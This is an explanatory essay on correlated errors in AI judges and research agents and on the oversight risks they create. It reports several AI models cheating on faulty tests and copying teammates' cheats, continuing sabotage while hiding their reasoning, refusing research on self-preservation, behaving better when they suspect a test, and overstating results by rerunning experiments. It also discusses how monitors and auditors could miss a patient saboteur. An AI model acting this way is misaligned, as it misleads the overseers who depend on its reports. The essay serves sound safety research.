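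Two models can fail on the same question without giving the same wrong answer. This matters when combining their results, because estimates that are wrong in opposite directions partly cancel, which identical estimates cannot do. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures shared failure and matching wrong answers separately. It multiplies the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is, by the chance that their wrong answers match.

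When one model grades another, the errors they share predictably raise the score. Suppose a judge model knows the right answer to 80% of questions, and a weaker model answers 60% correctly. Both are right on 55% of the questions and both are wrong on 15%. If their answers match on 60% of the questions both get wrong, a judge that accepts answers matching its own will mark 55% + 9% = 64% of the weaker model's answers as correct, 4 points above its actual accuracy.

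Suppose the same judge grades a stronger model that is right on 90% of the questions. The judge and the model are both right on 78% and both wrong on 8%, so the judge gives the model 78% + 4.8%, or about 83%, which is 7 points too low. The true gap of 30 points between the two graded models shrinks to 19. Kim and colleagues found that real judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. If developers used last year's model to grade a new, stronger one on a test of dangerous knowledge, they would tend to underestimate the danger.

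### Panels of judges

A panel has the same weakness if its members make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their majority verdict counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which reduced their effective number to 2.18 independent judges.

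The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the 71.8% its best single judge reached alone. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. On 29 of those 51, they also gave the same wrong label. As a result, about 9% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with roughly 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

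Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The average correlation between judges was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Human annotators were more independent, with an effective number about twice as high on the same kind of task.

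Even the effective number can make a panel look safer than it is, because it depends only on the average correlation between pairs of models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports a test in which 15 leading models all got the same 16 of 480 questions wrong. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation predicts far fewer such failures, though 16 questions are too few to estimate the difference precisely. A developer who relies on at least one model objecting should measure how often all the models fail together.

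### Two checkers that accept the same false claim

In the simplest kind of oversight, one model checks a claim that another has accepted, and people review the claim only if the two disagree. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) study what they call false agreement, where both models accept a false claim.

Let a and b be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The covariance of the errors is the probability that both occur minus ab. It also equals ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations, which gives

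false agreement = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)) × √(b(1 − b))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 9.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on five sets of claims. They asked the models directly and also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. The probes produced less false agreement than the models' own answers, but only because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as strongly correlated as the errors in the models' answers.

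Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The gain is so small because, under the formula, false agreement depends on how often each model accepts false claims as well as on ρ. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the model from the other family accepts 25%, false agreement is 9.5%. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across particular pairs, so developers would learn more by testing the pair they plan to use than by checking who made the models.

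Using models whose errors are much less correlated can be worth some loss of accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared AI judges on a benchmark of paired answers. Errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 when a leading model was paired with an open one.

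Suppose a leading model accepts 5% of false claims. If a second leading model with the same error rate checks its work, and their errors have a correlation of 0.42, both models would accept 2.2% of false claims. If the checker is instead an open model that accepts 15% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.07, both would accept 1.3%. The open model misses more errors on its own but catches more of those the leading model misses. This advantage may not carry over to other work, because on a set of safety judgements the Gemini models' errors were about as correlated as those of the open models.

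### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Researchers usually turn to a second model because they don't know the right answers, so they can't calculate false agreement directly. Gorbett and colleagues instead give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one of the two is false, so if both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same falsehood, even if the researchers don't know which claim it is. The share of pairs on which this happens, called the consistency floor, is the lowest that false agreement can be.

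In their illustration, two models judge 100 such pairs. Both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which someone without the answers can't distinguish from a correct verdict.

After correcting for the models' general tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the floor revealed between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in the models' direct answers, depending on the set of claims. It would reveal much less in models trained to avoid contradicting themselves, because a model that is consistently wrong would have a floor close to zero however many errors it shared with others. A low floor is therefore no evidence that models share few errors, although a high one is a clear warning that they share many.

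People can also review some of the claims that both models accept. On four sets of claims, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank the accepted claims by how likely they were to be false. Between 31% and 48% of the claims ranked in the top tenth were shared errors, compared with 5% to 18% of the same number of claims chosen at random. The detector needed labelled examples, and it did noticeably worse on kinds of claims it had not seen in training.

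### Cheating that spreads between agents

Errors can also become correlated after the work begins, if agents see one another's results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent that made the faulty test pass was therefore cheating.

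Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. What they saw in that record greatly affected how often they cheated. The table combines results from three of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
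|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, rejected by an AI reviewer in nearly every case | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
| An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

This turns nearly independent errors into nearly identical ones. Suppose half of a large number of 16-agent teams see an accepted cheat and half see only honest work, with cheating rates of 94% and 4% respectively. Across all the teams, the correlation between two teammates' decisions to cheat is about 0.81, which makes 16 agents equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Yet all the agents run on the same unchanged model, and someone who had tested that model by itself would have expected little cheating.

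Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copy accepted cheats. Acceptance may signal permission, or the cheat may simply provide a method that works. There is evidence for both. Among agents working alone, adding a sentence saying that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests raised cheating to 30 cases in 68, although nobody had shown them a cheat, compared with 4 in 68 in a team with an empty record and no such sentence. But many agents also copied cheats that the record marked as rejected, which is hard to explain by permission alone. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% still copied the cheat.

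Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one persistent cheater in each network and did not label any code as accepted. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

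The cheating did not spread to the networks' second problem, on which none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a different experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so how models rank may depend on the setting.

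Vaid controlled what each agent saw, so he could show that exposure caused the cheating. Real incidents are harder to interpret. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a group of agents that appeared to pick up bad behaviour from a message board. But they would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

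Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach a team before any cheat is accepted. Developers could also keep agents' work apart until each has submitted a result. This would prevent copying, but the agents would lose the chance to learn from one another, and it would not prevent mistakes they share because they run on the same model.

### Which way the shared errors point

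A mistake that every model repeats does not necessarily favour a particular research conclusion. Fortuna and Bertalanič show this most clearly, because they recorded whether each model's estimates were too high or too low. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, and the typical model switched at about two million. The tendency varied in strength. At a middling strength, a model would overestimate 200 by a factor of about 16 and underestimate 20 billion by the same factor.

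A research program that asked these models only about small quantities would therefore get answers that were too high, however many of the models it used. If it asked about both small and large quantities, the errors would partly cancel. This tendency explained only about 17% of the error that a typical model repeated across its runs, and most of the rest varied from question to question for unknown reasons.

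The cancellation was incomplete, and every model's estimates were somewhat too high on average across all the questions, though for five of the 15 models the excess was small enough to be chance. Combining the 15 models did not reduce the average bias, because their biases all had the same sign. If the biases had been independent, combining the models would have cut the average bias to about a quarter.

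The nine-judge panel's errors also leaned in one direction. On the pairs that every judge got wrong, about half of the mistakes were false reports of a contradiction, although only 16.5% of all pairs were real contradictions. A researcher who used the panel to measure how often a chatbot contradicts itself would probably get too high a figure. If the researcher were comparing two chatbots, the overcounts might cancel out.

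The cheating in Vaid's experiments always makes a program look as if it works. If agents cheated in the same way when testing a new safety method, the method would look better than it is. But if they cheated equally when testing the method it was meant to replace, both would look better than they are, and the comparison between them might still be about right.

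## AI research agents and the consistency that sabotage would need

Agents that cheat to pass a faulty test make their own work look finished. Deliberate sabotage would instead require an agent to spoil research it could have done well. The UK's AI Security Institute has twice tested whether models do this when working as research assistants.

### Two searches for sabotage

AISI shared its first results in November 2025. Souly and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 simulated jobs inside an AI company. Another AI model played the user and made up the output of the commands the tested model ran. In some tasks, the tested model had to generate training data that would change how a second model behaved. In others, it summarised experiments or chose a monitor. Each task offered ways to do a worse job than necessary. Such sabotage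 would have had a direction, because it would generally have left the second model unchanged or closer to the tested model's own values.

An AI grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. People read some of the flagged runs and found only false alarms. In these, the model had usually given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. Souly and colleagues could not rule out that a few of these choices were attempts at sabotage, but thought the models had more likely misunderstood the task.

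UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, expanded the set to 297 scenarios. Kirk, Souly and colleagues ran them on four newer Claude models and again found no unprompted sabotage. They also added a second test, in which the tested model took over partway through work that another model had already begun to sabotage.

| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Actively continued sabotage | Hid its reasoning when it continued |
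|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | none | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 4% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (pre-release) | none | 0% | – |

The last column covers cases where the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it. Mythos Preview usually presented such work to the user as harmless, and AISI does not know why it did this much more often than the other models.

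A model that continues someone else's sabotage also biases results in the same direction, so handovers could in principle make errors more consistent. But if models continue sabotage at most 7% of the time, most attempts would stop at the first handover. The damage might still remain, because a model can build on a corrupted result without noticing the problem.

Finding no unprompted sabotage in 297 scenarios also limits how common it can be. If a model ran each scenario once and the scenarios resembled its real work, a true rate of 1% would have produced at least one case about 95% of the time. In the 400-study example, a filter catches 46% of harmful answers, and developers will release it if the pooled estimate reaches 50%. Sabotage in 1% of the studies could not change that decision. Even if every sabotaged study gave a catch rate of 100%, the pooled estimate would rise by only about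 half a percentage point.

This reasoning does not cover newer models, or studies that count for more than the others. It also depends on the models behaving the same way in tests as they do in actual research.

### Refusing some studies and not others

In the first AISI study, the pre-release Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, depending mainly on the purpose of the research. They were much more likely to refuse work that would make models less inclined to preserve themselves, or less ready to report suspected wrongdoing to outsiders, than work on mathematics or coding. Telling a model that the research would change it rather than another model made no overall difference.

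Refusals of this kind bias research in one direction, even though they falsify nothing. A model that refuses to help reduce self-preservation may also refuse to help increase it, but the second refusal doesn't offset the first because hardly anyone asks for that help. The refusals therefore slow research on making models easier to control relative to other research.

Selective refusal can also bias a pooled estimate. Suppose a company plans 400 studies of how often its models misbehave. The 100 studies of self-preservation would find misbehaviour in 50% of cases and the other 300 would find it in 30%, for an average of 35%. If an agent refuses half of the self-preservation studies and nobody else does them, the average of the 350 completed studies is about 33%. If it refuses all 100, the average is 30%.

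But a refusal is easy to notice, so the company can give the task to a person or another model. AISI's own researchers also encountered refusals outside the simulations. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help one of them alter transcripts so that models reported being in real use during a test. Sonnet 4.5 agreed after the researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered, but the pre-release Opus 4.5 still refused.

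By the second study, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 hardly ever refused, but Kirk and colleagues note that all four models sometimes completed only part of a task. If models left unfinished the same kinds of work that earlier models refused, the effect on the average would be similar, and researchers would be less likely to notice it.

### When models suspect a test

Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36% of the first study's cases when it could reason before answering. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 17%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI could not see that model's reasoning.

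Souly and colleagues investigated how models could recognize the tests. They took ordinary coding tasks from AISI's own use of Claude and reran them in the simulation. Models could not reliably tell these runs from the originals, so the simulated environment was fairly convincing. But when asked, models could distinguish the sabotage scenarios from ordinary use, often because the scenarios involved sensitive work.

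This kind of suspicion does not necessarily invalidate a test. If sensitive work also makes a model suspicious in a real company, the model may behave the same way there as in the test. The test misleads when it contains a clue that the real job would lack and the model's behaviour depends on whether it believes it is being tested.

Some evidence now suggests that behaviour can depend on this belief. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) described a quick experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they concern cheating on one task, not sabotage of research.

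If suspicion reduced sabotage by the same factor of about five, the 1% limit from the 297 scenarios would rise to 5%. Even then, sabotage could raise the filter estimate by at most 0.027, which is less than the 0.04 needed to change the decision. But a model that never sabotaged anything when it suspected a test would pass all 297 scenarios, however often it sabotaged work elsewhere.

A model's suspicion that its situation is simulated can also give evaluators a reason to dismiss bad behaviour. During a test of hacking skills in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through software they might use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in replications the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that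 attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think nothing is real.

### Errors that look like success

Although AISI found no sabotage, other researchers have found that agents' mistakes tend to make their work look more successful than it is. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip and asked them to invent a training method for language models. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for the slower training of Sol's method, and Fable 5's did not improve performance at all.

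Both models overstated what they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the best result. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods as newer than they were. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

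Reruns turn random error into a directional bias very quickly. One run is equally likely to land above or below the truth. If an agent reports the best of k runs, the result is too low only if all k are, so

p = 1 − 0.5ᵏ

Suppose the agents in all 400 filter studies do this, and each run's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Runs per study | Directional consistency (p) | Shift in the pooled estimate |
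|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.085 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.116 |

Running each study twice and keeping the better result would be enough to get the bad filter released. If agents ran each study five times and kept the best result, it would be enough for about a third of them to do this. The table's figures apply only if all of a study's error varies from run to run, because repeating the work gives an agent no choice over an error that is the same every time.

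Other observations fit the same pattern. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking abilities. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples.

Agents that exaggerate their success can bias safety results in either direction, depending on what people ask them to achieve. An agent that overstates how well it built a filter makes the filter look better, while one that overstates how well it broke the filter makes it look worse. A model that cheats on a test of hacking ability may also appear more dangerous than it is.

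Developers could take advantage of this by giving half the agents the opposite goal. If 200 agents try to show that the filter works and report the better of two runs, while 200 try to show that it fails and report the worse of two, their errors cancel on average. The two groups probably won't exaggerate equally, because others can easily repeat a successful attack on a filter but will find it hard to check a claim that no attack works.

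### The argument that no saboteur is necessary

Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside and ask whether honest agents could still produce a badly mistaken safety assessment. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria. Human judgement is good enough for some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but the argument concerns those on which it is systematically wrong.

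Safety research requires many judgment calls, because nobody can safely give a dangerous system the opportunity to cause a disaster to see whether it does. Researchers instead use substitutes such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then decide how much they can infer from the results about the system they care about. Even tasks that seem well defined require such decisions. For example, an agent that automatically searches for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviour to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

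Training for human approval makes the problem harder to see. Suppose agents make ten obvious mistakes and ten subtle ones per hundred reports, and reviewers catch nine of the obvious ones and one of the subtle ones. Ten mistakes get through. Developers then train the agents to avoid whatever reviewers reject, until they make one obvious mistake and nine subtle ones per hundred reports. At the same rates, reviewers now catch an average of 1.8 mistakes instead of 10, which looks like an 82% improvement, but the number that get through has fallen by only 18%, from 10 to 8.2.

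When people combine the reports, the errors in them may not be independent. Agents built on the same weights are likely to share mistakes, as tests of existing models show, and human reviewers share some too. Bowkis and colleagues add that comparing papers two at a time may not reveal the problem. In an extreme example, papers A and B each have an even chance of being wrong, independently of each other, and paper C is wrong if A and B are both right or both wrong. Errors in any two of the papers are then uncorrelated, but all three papers are wrong a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth if all three were independent.

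The relationships between papers can also change suddenly. A group of papers may all assume that a model cannot influence its own training. The assumption does no harm while it is true, but if a later model learns to influence its training, all the papers become unreliable at once. Choosing a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but if an agent chooses them, people must trust its judgement.

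Official estimates of sabotage risk do not necessarily cover errors of this kind. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of Mythos Preview published in April, explicitly excludes risks from honest mistakes, so its rating of "very low" does not apply to them.

The argument is persuasive about why errors might go unnoticed, but it gives no estimate of their size. A systematic error also does not necessarily make a system look safe, because the direction of the error depends partly on who approves the work and what they want from it.

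### Failures that a benchmark can measure

Agents do much better on tasks with a test they cannot easily game. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce familiar faults in small language models. The researchers chose faults that already had benchmarks, and they present this work as safer to automate than the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

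Their precautions deal with several of the ways in which an agent could make a method look better than it is:

- Each agent had to describe its method in writing before it saw any results, and could not change the description afterwards.
- A monitor read the code and rejected forbidden shortcuts. Another rejected methods whose code did not match their description.
- A separate program scored the trained model, so the agents never saw the test questions.
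- The score combined several benchmarks in such a way that failing to improve on any one of them reduced the total to zero.

The researchers also kept one benchmark secret for each fault. For all ten faults, the method that scored highest on the agents' benchmarks beat the untrained model on the secret one. Simulated conversations, which were not used to choose the methods, also showed less of the bad behaviour in almost every comparison. When agents worked with only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over in this way.

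Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which monitoring found cheating. One common form was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, much as Epoch AI's agents had done. If 2.4% of the filter studies had estimates that were 0.10 too high, the pooled estimate would rise by only 0.0024. Undetected cheating would have to be about 17 times as common as that to change the decision.

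These results are good evidence that a well-designed test can limit overstatement. They do not refute Bowkis and colleagues, since people had already done the hard part by choosing the faults and the benchmarks. If those benchmarks measured the wrong thing, the agents would reliably improve the wrong thing. The code monitor also ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have missed some of the problems they missed. And according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, evaluations of research agents in general cover only narrow tasks with easily verified answers, while real AI research can be much more open-ended.

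### A drive that is active in one study out of ten

A model's behaviour can depend on the topic, as the refusals in AISI's first study show. Suppose an agent has a drive to make the filter look good, but the drive is active in only 40 of the 400 studies. In those 40, it always raises the result by 0.10. The errors in the other 360 are also 0.10 in size but have no common direction.

If every study has equal weight, the drive raises the pooled estimate by 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, from 0.46 to 0.47, and the developers correctly hold the filter back. To reach 0.50 with equal weights, the agent would have to add 0.40 to each of the 40 results. Those results would then show the filter catching about 86% of harmful answers while other studies show 36% or 56%, and someone would probably notice the difference.

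But the 40 studies may be large, precise or unusually relevant. If they have half the total weight, the shift is 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 and the developers release the filter. More generally, let w be the share of the weight held by studies in which the drive is active, s the size of its effect, and q the share of that weight on which it pushes upwards. Then

shift = ws(2q − 1)

| Weight of the 40 studies (w) | Share pushed upwards (q) | Shift | Decision |
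|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0.01 | correct |
| 40% | 100% | 0.04 | on the line |
| 50% | 100% | 0.05 | wrong |
| 50% | 90% | 0.04 | on the line |
| 50% | 75% | 0.025 | correct |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | correct |

For 40 studies to hold 40% of the weight, each must count six times as much as an ordinary one. This is quite possible when analysts weight studies by precision, since a study with six times as many observations would get that much weight.

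The last row shows what happens if the drive's direction varies. For example, the agent might exaggerate the filter's success in studies of violence but understate it in studies of politics, so that the two effects offset each other. The effects offset each other much less reliably when there are only a few such contexts, however many studies each contains. If half the weight is divided equally among four contexts, each equally likely to push up or down, there is a one in 16 chance that all four will push up and cause the wrong decision. With two contexts the chance is one in four, and with one it is one in two.

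The *Alignment Risk Update* makes a similar distinction. Anthropic expects some bad habits to survive training in particular contexts, but sees no reason for them to be consistent across contexts, strategic or hidden. It therefore thinks they are unlikely to cause serious harm at current capability levels. Its main concern is that a context that brings out the bad behaviour may also happen to be a good opportunity to do damage, which it considers rare but possible.

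The refusals suggest one way this could happen. They were most common in research on models' self-preservation and autonomy, topics that would also be important in a safety assessment. A drive tied to those topics would affect a small share of all research but a large share of the evidence used to decide whether to release a model.

The average over all research may also be the wrong measure. Forty studies are a tenth of a program of 400, but if they are the only studies of whether the filter works in one language, the program's estimate for that language will be off by the full 0.10.

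### Whether consistency would expose a saboteur

A saboteur who relies on many small errors has to make them share a direction to change the conclusion, and someone can look for that pattern. Each additional act also raises the chance of discovery. Suppose monitors have a 2% chance of catching each act. An agent that spoils 160 equally weighted studies, the number it would need to release the filter, has a 96% chance of being caught at least once. An agent that needs to spoil only 40 heavily weighted studies has a 55% chance.

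One discovery may not be enough to expose a campaign, though. In AISI's first study, human reviewers read the flagged runs and concluded that the models had probably misunderstood the task. That was a sensible judgement about each run, but a patient saboteur's runs might look the same when reviewed individually. Reviewers would learn more from checking whether many such mistakes lean in the same direction than from examining any single one.

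An auditor looking for that direction can learn more from checking the ten most heavily weighted studies than from checking a hundred at random. With 40 spoiled studies out of 400, only 55% of all the errors point upwards. A random sample of 100 errors would be expected to contain 55 upward ones, and a program with no directional bias would produce at least that many nearly one time in five. If the 40 spoiled studies hold half the weight, the auditor should start with the heaviest studies. The first ten would all err upwards, which would happen by chance in about one in a thousand unbiased programs.

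Honest errors can also favor one direction, which makes a saboteur harder to identify. Agents that report the better of two runs produce a p of 0.75 without intending sabotage. The auditor would know that the pooled estimate was too high and could correct it or demand better evidence, but would not know whether the bias was deliberate.

A saboteur also has less to do if honest errors already lean the way it wants. Suppose honest errors in the filter studies point upwards 65% of the time, which raises the estimate by 0.03. If the studies are weighted equally, the saboteur could then bring p to 0.70, and the estimate to the developers' line, by spoiling one study in seven. Without the honest lean, it would have to spoil two in five. The extra lean is also hard to detect. Distinguishing a p of 0.70 from 0.50 takes at least 25 errors, but distinguishing it from 0.65 takes about 360, even if the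 auditor knows exactly how honest agents err.

Anthropic makes a broader argument from consistency. Its *Alignment Risk Update* says that if Claude Opus 4.6 or earlier models had consistently pursued dangerous goals, their heavy use would have produced warning signs, and that a successor trained in a similar way probably lacks such goals too. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* calls this argument weak. Anthropic now gives it less weight because Mythos Preview was a larger advance in capability than previous releases. The company also accepts that a model could in principle decide that it cannot risk discovery and do nothing noticeable for months, though it thinks this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and earlier models.

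The absence of warning signs is strong evidence against a drive that is active everywhere, because the company would have had many chances to notice it. It is weaker evidence against a drive that is active only in research on a particular topic. Such a drive might appear in few of the conversations the company monitors but in most of the studies on one important question.

The larger difficulty is that an auditor cannot tell which way a doubtful judgement pushed a result if nobody knows the right answer. A saboteur also does not need to push results in a particular direction if developers treat a failure to find danger as a sign of safety, because faults that only make a test less sensitive will then favour release.

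Human reviewers are not a dependable substitute. Treutlein and colleagues report that an audit caught models trained to sabotage openly, but *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) found that hidden sabotage was much harder to catch.

Researchers can create a reference by giving agents problems whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research projects that are too recent for the agents to have seen in training. Researchers would then know the size and direction of each agent's error, and could choose problems from the topics where they most suspect directional bias. If ten agents worked on such problems and all ten made the filter look better than it was, the auditor would have the same evidence as from the ten heaviest studies, without knowing the truth about any of the 400.

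These problems do not stay useful for long. By the time Epoch AI finished its test, newer models had probably seen the human method in training. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly reconstructing that method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Researchers need a steady supply of new results that they can withhold until the agents have finished. The problems must also look like ordinary work, because a model that recognises a test may make honest errors on it and biased ones elsewhere.
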